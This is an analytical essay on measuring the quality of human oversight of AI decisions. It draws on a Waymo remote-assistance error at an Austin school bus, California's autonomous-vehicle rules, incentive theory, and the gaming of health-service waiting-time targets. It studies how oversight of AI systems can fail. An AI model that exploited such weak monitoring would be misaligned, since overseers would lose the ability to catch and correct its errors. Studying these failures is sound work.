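# Measuring the quality of human oversight of AI, not only its speed and availability

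## Human oversight of AI decisions and how its service is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's decisions and have the power to change or stop them. Radiologists correct AI-written reports on scans, recruiters check automated matches between applicants and jobs, and staff in operations centres advise driverless cars when the software cannot decide what to do. People who check AI decisions are generally called reviewers, though their job titles vary. Organisations often track how fast reviewers respond and how much of the day one is available. Neither figure measures whether reviewers correct mistakes.

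### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises Waymo's cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

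The account is preliminary and does not identify a cause. It also does not give the agent's response time, so the case is not evidence that the agent answered too quickly. It does establish that the car was right to stop at first and asked a sensible question, and that a person was available to answer but gave the wrong answer.

Waymo responds to such worries in *Advice, not control* (2026), explaining that its agents only advise and that the driving software can use or reject what they send. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin case against that assurance. The case shows that the software can accept bad advice, but a single case cannot show how often it does.

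Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars passed stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 of the vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) attributes the query to the fact that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating every affected car. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, St-Pierre (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. These counts do not distinguish violations that followed an agent's wrong answer from those the software committed unaided.

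### What California's time limits secure

California had good reason to write response times into law. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The figures come from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

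California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that autonomous vehicle companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials may close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. According to the California State Assembly paper, from 1 July 2026 whoever answers the emergency line must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so companies cannot use a switchboard that only takes messages.

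A firefighter with a robotaxi stopped on the hose line has to reach someone at the company before the quality of its advice matters. The 30-second limit addresses that problem directly, but it covers only the time until a person picks up, and the car may still be on the hose at that point.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the company's duty as directing its fleet to leave or avoid the area, so the two-minute limit applies only to sending that instruction. An earlier wording, still visible among the deletions in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), defined the closed area as one where driverless vehicles may not operate at all. The department changed it after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. A company whose cars stay in a closed area can still face restrictions on its permit or lose it, but there is no time limit for the cars to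 leave.

California also collects some data on results. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must include how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

These California rules don't apply in Texas, and they would not have caught the exchange in Austin even if they did. The time limits cover contact between an emergency official and the company, whereas in Austin the car's software sent a question to one of the company's own agents. California treats such agents separately, as "remote assistants". The California State Assembly paper lists the state's requirements for them, which include a valid driving licence, training and certification, but not a minimum rate of correct answers. The reports on stuck cars would not help either, because a car that receives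 a wrong "No" and drives on does not get stuck. A police officer who happened to see the incident could issue a notice of noncompliance, but the rules specify no penalty for it.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor what the system does and produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Speed is not part of that criterion, though an intervention that comes too late will not meet it.

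Monitoring and intervention can fail in different ways. To monitor well, the reviewer needs the right information, and has to notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To intervene well, the reviewer needs the authority and skill to act, and an available action that would help. The agent in Austin was able to act effectively, since the car moved off after the reply. The failure happened earlier. A poor view of the bus, a missed light and a misread question would each have led to the same "No", but each would need a different remedy. The NTSB has not said which it was, if any.

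Reviewers also differ in how they are involved in the decision. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg classified these arrangements in a talk. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise it in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on a 2025 research seminar. Three of these arrangements matter most for measurement.

- **Approving each decision.** Nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it. Every case passes through the reviewer's hands, so every case has a waiting time.
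- **Watching and stepping in.** The system acts alone while a person follows its work and can stop or override it. If the watcher overlooks an error there is no response, and so no response time to record.
- **Hearing appeals.** A person examines a decision after someone has contested it. The reviewer sees only the cases that somebody took the trouble to bring, and people rarely contest a mistake in their own favour.

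Waymo's arrangement fits none of these neatly. Waymo stresses that its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a group of vehicles, but respond when a vehicle requests help. The seminar's working group on autonomous driving described much the same arrangement, in which one person is responsible for a fleet and the vehicles refer critical situations to that person, and treated it as oversight. The weakness is that the software being overseen does most of the monitoring. If it mistakes a school bus for a parked coach with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for help. The agents' response times, however short, cover only the cases in which the software registered uncertainty.

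Some oversight is slower. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, people study many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Waymo's software recall is an example of systemic oversight. A promise to answer within seconds makes sense only for real-time oversight.

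### Service levels and their appeal

A service level is a promised standard of speed or availability. In its common form it has a time limit and a share of cases that must meet it:

service level = cases answered within the time limit ÷ all cases

A call centre that promises to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds can keep that promise however long the other 20% wait. California's rule for first responders is stricter in form, because it sets no percentage and so covers every call.

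Four measures are most common when organisations apply this idea to reviewers. The right-hand column shows what the exchange in Austin would contribute to each measure.

| Measure | What it counts | The Austin exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | Time from a request to the first human reply | One reply, however long it took |
| Time to closure | Time from a request to the end of the case | The same moment, if the reply ended the request |
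| Staffed hours | Hours in which a reviewer is on duty | An agent was on duty |
| Share of cases reviewed | Cases a person looked at ÷ all cases | One more reviewed case |

A correct "Yes" would have produced the same entries.

Managers still have sensible reasons for using such figures. They cost almost nothing to collect, because the software that routes a request to a reviewer already logs when the request arrived and when the reply went out. They are also available immediately, so a manager who sees the queue lengthening at eight in the morning can call in more staff by nine. Waymo keeps counts of its cars' requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. Where a contractor supplies the reviewers, both sides can read the same timestamps and agree on whether the contractor kept its promise.

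Response time is an appealing measure largely because nobody has to decide who was right, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a decision was correct. In Austin, deciding who was right took video evidence and federal investigators, who published their preliminary account seven weeks after the event and had still not settled on a cause. That was an easy case, since the stop arms were either out or not, but two experienced recruiters may not agree on whether a recruiter should have overruled an automated rejection. Gaube and colleagues also worry that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of questioning them.

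### Resources, process and outcome

The figures can be sorted by what they describe. Resource measures count what an organisation puts into oversight, process measures describe how the work is done, and outcome measures describe what happened to the decisions. Letters that the driverless-vehicle companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026 contain a real example of each. His office published the letters in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) and also contains replies from Waymo and Tesla.

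Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. This is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once.

As a process measure, Waymo reported that the average time between a car's request and an agent's advice was "a matter of seconds". This is easy to confuse with latency, the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent, for which the company gave medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Latency does not include the time an agent spends looking at the scene.

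At Tesla, senior staff pick help requests at random and judge whether the operator took the correct action. The share of actions they judge correct would be an outcome measure. It takes more work than recording a timestamp, because a qualified person has to review each sampled case, and its accuracy depends on that person's judgment.

All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in, though several gave latency to the millisecond. Waymo measures its agents on "correctness and handling time", so it evidently has some record of how often they are right, but in its letter it gave a rough figure for speed and none for correctness. Markey also asked for a description of any crash or near miss involving remote assistance. Waymo declined to share logs of individual incidents, saying they would help competitors.

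Waymo did offer other evidence. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of its centres in 2025 and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. This is useful evidence about process, but an agent can follow approved procedure and still give a car the wrong answer. Waymo also reported that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This outcome measure is important for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but it covers cars and agents together. By Waymo's account, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies, so the agents could be wrong fairly often without changing the crash figure much. To isolate what human reviewers add, the seminar group on evaluation described in Langer and colleagues suggested measuring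 how an AI system performs with and without oversight.

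## Why a speed target can be met while its purpose fails

A manager who sets a speed target for reviewers usually wants more than speed. The hope is that a team which answers in time also catches the AI's mistakes. The case against relying on that hope has three premises:

1. The speed figure covers one part of the job, and the organisation treats it as if it covered the whole.
2. Reviewers respond to what the organisation rewards.
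3. Time and attention are limited, so effort that goes into the measured part comes out of the unmeasured part.

If all three premises hold, response times can improve while reviewers correct fewer mistakes, even if nobody falsifies anything. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and whether the conclusion follows for a given queue depends mostly on the third.

### A part that stands for the whole

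Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, call the first premise synecdoche, taking a part for the whole. They sort the things an organisation cares about by how well it can measure them. Some have good measures, which a manager can read like a dial. Others have imperfect measures, or "tin openers", which give someone a reason to investigate but don't settle the question. The rest have no usable data. In a queue of AI decisions, waiting time has a good measure. The correctness of the reviewer's answer has an imperfect one at best, and many organisations collect no data on it.

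Sometimes, though, the part that a target measures is most of what matters. English hospital waits fell "sharply and steadily" under targets, according to Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics account of Bevan's research, and patients value a shorter wait for its own sake. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, cites formal work that separates cases where optimising a stand-in measure serves the real goal from cases where it does harm. So the first premise has to be judged separately for each figure and queue. It is weak for the emergency phone lines that California regulates and strong for a request like the one in Austin.

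A figure can also start out as a good stand-in and stop being one when it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the original wording: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

Goodhart's law comes from a remark Goodhart made about central banks in Sydney in 1975. The banks had targeted the measures of money supply that tracked national income most steadily, and those relationships then broke down. The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that an anonymous blog reposted. The account describes the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation, and Radix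 UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart calling it a throwaway line in a speech. The law is a good warning, but it does not prove that every target fails.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could arise in a review queue. A manager who picks out the fastest reviewers is partly picking those who happened to get easy cases (regressional). Cutting reviews from twelve minutes to ten may do no harm, but that reveals little about the effect of cutting them to two (extremal). Experienced reviewers may be both faster and more accurate, but ordering novices to match their pace makes the novices faster without making them more experienced (causal). A reviewer whose goals differ from the manager's can close a case and reopen it to restart the clock (adversarial). The first three mechanisms can occur even when everyone shares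 the manager's goals.

### What reviewers do with a reward

The psychologist Donald Campbell looked more closely at the people behind the figures in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell (2011) writes in the reprint, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the work itself as well as the figure's loss of meaning.

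One of Campbell's examples resembles a review queue. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, though he takes it seriously.

The easier a measure is to game, the more gaming we should expect. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people alter the data that feed a scoring formula until a further change would take more effort than it is worth. If the effort rises with the square of the change, the size of the change equals the item's weight in the formula divided by a factor for how hard the item is to alter. Closing a case unread takes a reviewer almost no effort, so by this logic even a modest reward could change the figures a lot.

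Many reviewers are professionals, however, and a radiologist still cares about finding tumours when a dashboard displays minutes per scan. Bevan and Hood allow for this by distinguishing four types of motive. Their examples are hospitals and doctors, but the types also apply to reviewers.

- **Saints** report their own failings, even if they don't share all of management's goals. One London hospital trust suspended its own heart and lung transplants after bad results. A saintly reviewer would tell the manager that yesterday's last forty approvals went through unread.
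- **Honest triers** broadly share the goals. They do not advertise their failures, but they do not massage the data either. Such a reviewer misses the target and lets the figure show it.
- **Reactive gamers** also broadly share the goals, but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. Near the end of a shift, they approve what is left.
- **Rational maniacs** do not share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. In a review queue it might be a recruiter who overrides the software to favour friends and then edits the log.

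Only the gamers and the maniacs game a target, so it is fairly safe as long as most people are saints or honest triers. Bevan and Hood doubt that this majority will last. Honest triers see colleagues rewarded for gaming and learn that they lose out by being honest, so some of them start to game as well. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good.

Reviewers as a group can become less conscientious even if no individual does. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can decline a paper, accept it and shirk, or accept it and do the work. As AI improves, shirking becomes more rewarding, and less conscientious people who used to decline begin to accept. The pool of reviewers grows while average effort falls. This is a model's prediction, but it gives managers a reason not to assume that next year's reviewers will be as conscientious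 as this year's.

The reward for speed can be better career prospects instead of a bonus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says oversight is real only if overriding the AI does not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric, meaning a count of cases per hour or day. If approval takes one click and an override takes a written explanation, such a count penalises every override.

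Dropping the metric may not be enough, because a high volume of work can have a similar effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, and this can happen long before any visible failure.

### A reviewer with two tasks

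Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) treated the third premise formally in a well-known paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when only some of them can be measured. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may give up teaching creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

Put a reviewer in the teacher's place. The reviewer chooses e₁, the effort that goes into closing cases quickly, and e₂, the effort that goes into checking them. The employer sees only a record x of the first and pays a wage that depends on it:

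x = e₁ + noise

wage = β + αx

Here β is fixed pay and α is the reward for each unit of recorded speed. The reviewer weighs the wage against C, the personal burden of all this effort. The employer gains B from the work and must decide how large α should be.

Suppose the employer raises α a little, and the reviewer puts more into speed. If the two kinds of effort draw on the same attention, checking becomes more tiring and the reviewer does less of it. For each unit added to e₁, e₂ falls by C₁₂/C₂₂. The term C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast checking gets harder as the reviewer does more of it. The employer gains B₁, the value of a little more speed, and loses B₂, the value of a little more checking, times C₁₂/C₂₂. The best reward is

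α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator accounts for risk. In it, r is the reviewer's dislike of uncertain pay, σ² is the noise in the record, and C₁₁ is how quickly going faster gets harder. Noise moves the best reward closer to zero but cannot change its sign. The formula assumes that the reviewer does some checking without extra pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a little more checking is worth twice as much as a little more speed (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2), that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and that the timestamps are perfect (σ² = 0). The best α is then 1 if the tasks do not interfere (C₁₂ = 0), but 0 if they compete moderately (C₁₂ = 0.5). In the second case, the employer should not pay for speed, even though it wants more speed and can measure it exactly.

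If C₁₂ is −0.5, the best α rises to 2. A negative C₁₂ means that effort on one task makes the other easier, which accounts for the objection that speed and quality can rise together, as they sometimes do. For example, a reviewer who works quickly through similar cases may keep the relevant rules fresh in mind and check each case with less strain. The formula depends on what happens when the same person speeds up, so finding that the quickest reviewers are also the most accurate is not enough to show that C₁₂ is negative, because that compares different people.

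Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The builder can put effort into finishing on time, which the owner can measure, or into care, which the owner cannot. The result assumes that both draw on the same supply of effort, that the builder is content to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage, and that the job is worthless without care. Under these conditions, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentives. The builder is then willing to divide effort however the owner asks, whereas any reward for punctuality would lead the builder to put all effort into finishing on time.

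This result applies to human oversight to the extent that an approval given without checking is worthless. It applies less well where a fast reply is valuable in itself. Professional ethos also matters differently here than under the second premise, because the reviewers whose checking a speed bonus can undermine are those who would check properly on a flat wage.

The model allows speed targets in some cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An organisation could give a speed target to the person who answers and routes requests, but not to the person who judges them.

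Another option is to pay reviewers directly for correct decisions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why this becomes expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is then correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Extra effort makes a difference only in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong, so the bonus needed to sustain a given effort grows in proportion to 1/p. If the AI improves from one error in ten to one in a hundred, the bonus has to be ten times as large. The paper also proves that more elaborate payment rules do not avoid this problem if they depend only on accuracy, although the required pay may grow more slowly.

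### Two minutes or seven

How much harm a speed target does depends on what a reviewer achieves in each minute, which an invented example can make concrete. A reviewer has 480 minutes in a day, and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. The first three minutes of each case go on reading, and the reviewer cannot catch anything before they are over. After t minutes, the chance of catching an error is

1 − exp(−(t − 3)/4)

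At two minutes a case, the reviewer closes 240 cases in a day and catches none of the 24 errors among them. At seven minutes, the reviewer closes about 69 cases and catches about 4.3 of the 6.9 errors. On a dashboard of closed cases, the two-minute day would score three and a half times as high.

Seven minutes is also close to the best pace in this example. At slower paces, the extra thoroughness no longer makes up for the cases the reviewer never reaches. If 240 cases arrive each day, the seven-minute pace leaves 171 unreviewed, and someone has to hire more reviewers, let those cases wait or let them through unchecked. Even if they all go through unchecked, about 19.7 errors take effect, compared with 24 at the two-minute pace.

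Now remove the reading time, so that the chance of catching an error is 1 − exp(−t/4) from the start.

| Minutes per case | Cases closed | AI errors among them | Caught, with reading time | Caught, without reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 24 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 120 | 12 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 69 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Short reviews now catch more in total. A two-minute review finds only 39% of the errors it meets, against 83% for a seven-minute one, but it meets three and a half times as many. The early minutes are the most productive, so it pays to spread them over many cases. With a reading time the early minutes produce nothing, and the reviewer has to spend them again on every new case. The same speed target is therefore harmful in one queue and helpful in the other. (The example leaves out correct decisions that a hurried reviewer wrongly overrides.)

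Yin and colleagues assume that effort has diminishing returns, which resembles the curve without reading time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This is evidence that hurried reviews are worse, but that is consistent with both curves, so it does not settle which curve is realistic or whether a hurried office catches fewer bad applications overall.

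*Flow-by-Flow* also gives a simple test of capacity. The number of cases, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available. At seven minutes per review, 240 cases need 1,680 minutes, but the reviewer has 480. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that a decision does not belong in a review queue if the time allowed is shorter than a competent reviewer needs. That advice is sound where there is a reading time, or something like it, but elsewhere a rule that demands long reviews could lead reviewers to catch fewer errors.

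### How targets shift the work

Bevan and Hood describe three effects that economists documented in Soviet planning, and each could appear in a queue of AI decisions.

The ratchet effect arises when managers base the next target on the last result. A Soviet factory director had reason to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a large surplus would become next year's minimum. A contractor that supplies reviewers has the same reason to hold back if each new contract bases its target on last year's response times. Holding back could help if the reviewers used the extra time for checking, but the speed target gives them no incentive to do so.

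Under the threshold effect, performance moves towards the limit from both sides. Suppose every case has a limit of five minutes. Reviewers who used to finish simple cases in one minute can take five, while difficult cases that need twelve also get five. Average review time might barely change, but the hard cases would get less attention than before. Managers cannot easily avoid both the threshold effect and the ratchet effect, because a target based on each team's own past speed strengthens the ratchet effect, and a common limit for everyone strengthens the threshold effect.

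Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting things that nobody measures. A reviewer under time pressure would probably make fewer overrides, because an override takes longer than an approval and earns no more credit.

When a team reports a good figure, a manager who doesn't know what types of people the reviewers are can't tell which of Bevan and Hood's four situations has occurred. The right-hand column applies each situation to a team that reports reviewing 95% of cases within five minutes.

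| Situation | In the review queue |
|---|---|
| All is well | Reviewers read the cases, correct the errors and finish in time |
| The measured work is good, but unmeasured work has suffered | Reviews are sound, but nobody tells the developers about recurring faults any more |
| The team hits the target and misses the point | Reviewers approve cases in time without reading them |
| The team missed the target and concealed it | Someone restarts the clock on late cases or moves them to a category without a limit |

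The usual management response, to investigate the teams that miss their targets, would pass over all four.

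## What hospital waiting-time targets did

From 2001, the government gave each hospital trust in England, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based largely on how long patients waited. Managers of slow hospitals could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that twelve hospitals received no stars in the first year and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

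Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were coming in. By the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. Bevan and Hood, who compiled these figures, could not measure how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically and much of it came from the organisations being rated.

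### Four hours in the emergency department

Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. People misjudge how long they have waited, so the 19-point gap is not a measure of cheating. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests waits really were getting shorter.

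Some hospitals met a waiting-time limit with an empty response, one that is made on time but does not serve its purpose. A second target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and staff at some of them put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

Other hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock did not start while patients were still in the ambulance. This is reclassification, which means changing a case's category, start time or status so that it no longer counts against the target. Those ambulances could not answer new calls in the meantime, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In 2005 a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that, as a result, patients in many places could not book an appointment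 more than 48 hours ahead.

Doctors also told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. The extra staff gave real care to the patients who came in then, but the resulting figure came from an unusual period and excluded people whose operations were cancelled.

In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

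It is hard to say how common this was. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following a wrong procedure made some of the adjustments, while others looked deliberate. The Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Most hospitals were probably not falsifying anything, but a good rating was still a poor guide to the quality of care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

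### Eight minutes for an ambulance

The ambulance target had a stronger medical case. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target was expected to save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with acute heart attacks.

English ambulance services came under the star ratings in 2002. In 2000–01, three of 32 services met the target for reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and by 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales had the same target without the ratings and never met it, and the Welsh government responded by lowering the required share of calls to 65% and then to 60%. Even in England, services improved only where the ratings put pressure on them. Their response to less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly improved.

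Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement then looked at the exact response times. If nobody alters the records, the number of responses should decline unevenly from minute to minute, with no jump at eight minutes. Several services had a cluster of responses just inside the limit and a shortage just outside it. The inspectors fitted a line to the responses recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. In most of the services with a marked break, the recorded number fell outside the range that chance would explain.

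Staff had "corrected" response times by hand in about a third of the services. The inspectors estimated that these corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, whereas results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that much of the improvement was genuine. They also warn that rounding can cause clusters. One service had a spike at every full minute because its staff rounded the times as they typed them in.

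Categorisation is a more serious problem than altered times. Each service set its own definition of a life-threatening (category A) call, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in eight minutes, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, which may mean that it was rare or that it is hard to detect. Altered times show up as a spike in a chart, but someone has to review the call itself to find a wrong category.

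A later audit gives some support to the second reading. In 2006 the Department of Health reported that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the time the ambulance took. In Wiltshire, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

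### Unlisted patients in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar problem at its hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. Its target was to give new patients an appointment within 14 days. For an interim report published in May 2014, the department's inspector general checked the records of 226 veterans. According to the hospital's figures, they had waited 24 days on average for a first primary care appointment, and 43% had waited more than 14 days. The inspector general found that they had waited 115 days on average, and that about 84% had waited more than 14 days.

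The investigators also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic waiting list, so reports based on that list could not show how long they had waited. Managers had a personal interest in the figures because waiting times counted towards their awards and pay rises.

The final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices at the Phoenix VA Health Care System* (2014), identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. The inspector general could not conclusively say that the delays had caused the deaths. The case is therefore much better evidence of false reporting than of how many people the false reports harmed.

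### Leaving the list in England

The current NHS standard for planned treatment is that 92% of people on the waiting list should have waited no more than 18 weeks since referral. Hospitals have not met it since 2016, and the government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) reports 65.3%, so the NHS met the interim target. The list then held 7.1 million cases but about 6.0 million people, because one person can be waiting for several treatments.

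A wait can end without treatment. The doctor may decide against treating the patient or choose to monitor the condition, and patients may decline treatment or die. Hospitals should report all these endings as completed cases. Every month, however, the list turns out shorter than the reported figures imply, and NHS England calls the difference "unreported removals":

unreported removals = list at the start + new cases − completed cases − list at the end

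The number of these removals is calculated by subtraction rather than counted individually, so it also reflects mistakes such as a wrongly reported new case.

Many unreported removals come from validation, in which staff check whether a case should still be on the list. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, distinguish three kinds. Technical validation removes duplicates and errors, administrative validation establishes whether the patient still needs treatment, and clinical validation identifies patients who have recovered or need a different service. This work is useful because a hospital can't plan properly when its list includes many people who have already paid for private treatment or left the country.

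Validation and unreported removals overlap but are not the same. If staff discover before the monthly deadline that a patient has had treatment, the hospital reports the case as completed. After the deadline, the case drops off the list without appearing in any month's completions, unless the hospital revises its old figures. Some referrals without an appointment sit on a separate booking list, and software removes them after 180 days if nobody acts. It is unclear how many of these referrals ever entered the official data.

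In 2025–26 the NHS paid hospitals to validate their waiting lists, at £33 for each "clock stop" (the event that ends a wait) above an agreed baseline. Payments for the year came to £32.5 million, enough for about 986,000 additional clock stops if all of it was paid at that rate. The Department of Health and Social Care says it does not hold figures on how many cases were removed through validation.

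The details of these payments appear in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). This annex is on the website of the UK's statistics regulator, but it came from Andrew (2026), the Conservative shadow health secretary, who enclosed it with a letter asking the regulator to look into the figures. The payment figures are usable because they are the government's own answers to questions in Parliament, but the judgments about which answers were incomplete are those of a political opponent of the government.

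#### March and April 2026

The share of cases within 18 weeks rose by 2.8 percentage points in the eleven months to February 2026, from 59.8% to 62.6%, and then by another 2.7 points in March alone. Experts cited by HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, attributed most of the March improvement to a record number of unreported removals (*Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*).

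Removals can have this effect because the target is a share of the list. Suppose 626 of 1,000 cases are within 18 weeks. If about 41 of the longer waits leave the list, the share rises from 62.6% to 65.3% (626 ÷ 959). The same proportion of the real list would be roughly 300,000 cases. The share rises by the same amount whether hospitals treat those patients or delete their records without treating them.

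Hospitals also provided more care. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) notes that sprints to meet a target often involve extra evening and weekend clinics, and the Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) mentions over £100 million of additional short-term funding. In April progress stalled and the list grew again. We would expect this if hospitals had hurried to clear old records before the deadline, but also if they had put on extra clinics they could not afford to continue, so we cannot tell from the stall which did more to raise the March figure.

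#### NHS England's reply

NHS England replies that unreported removals are nothing new. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* puts them at an average of 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. It also compares them with completed cases, using hospital records from 2025:

| | Unreported removals | Completed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
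| Patient missed the first appointment | 11% | 1% |
| Some outpatient or inpatient activity | at least 73% | at least 87% |

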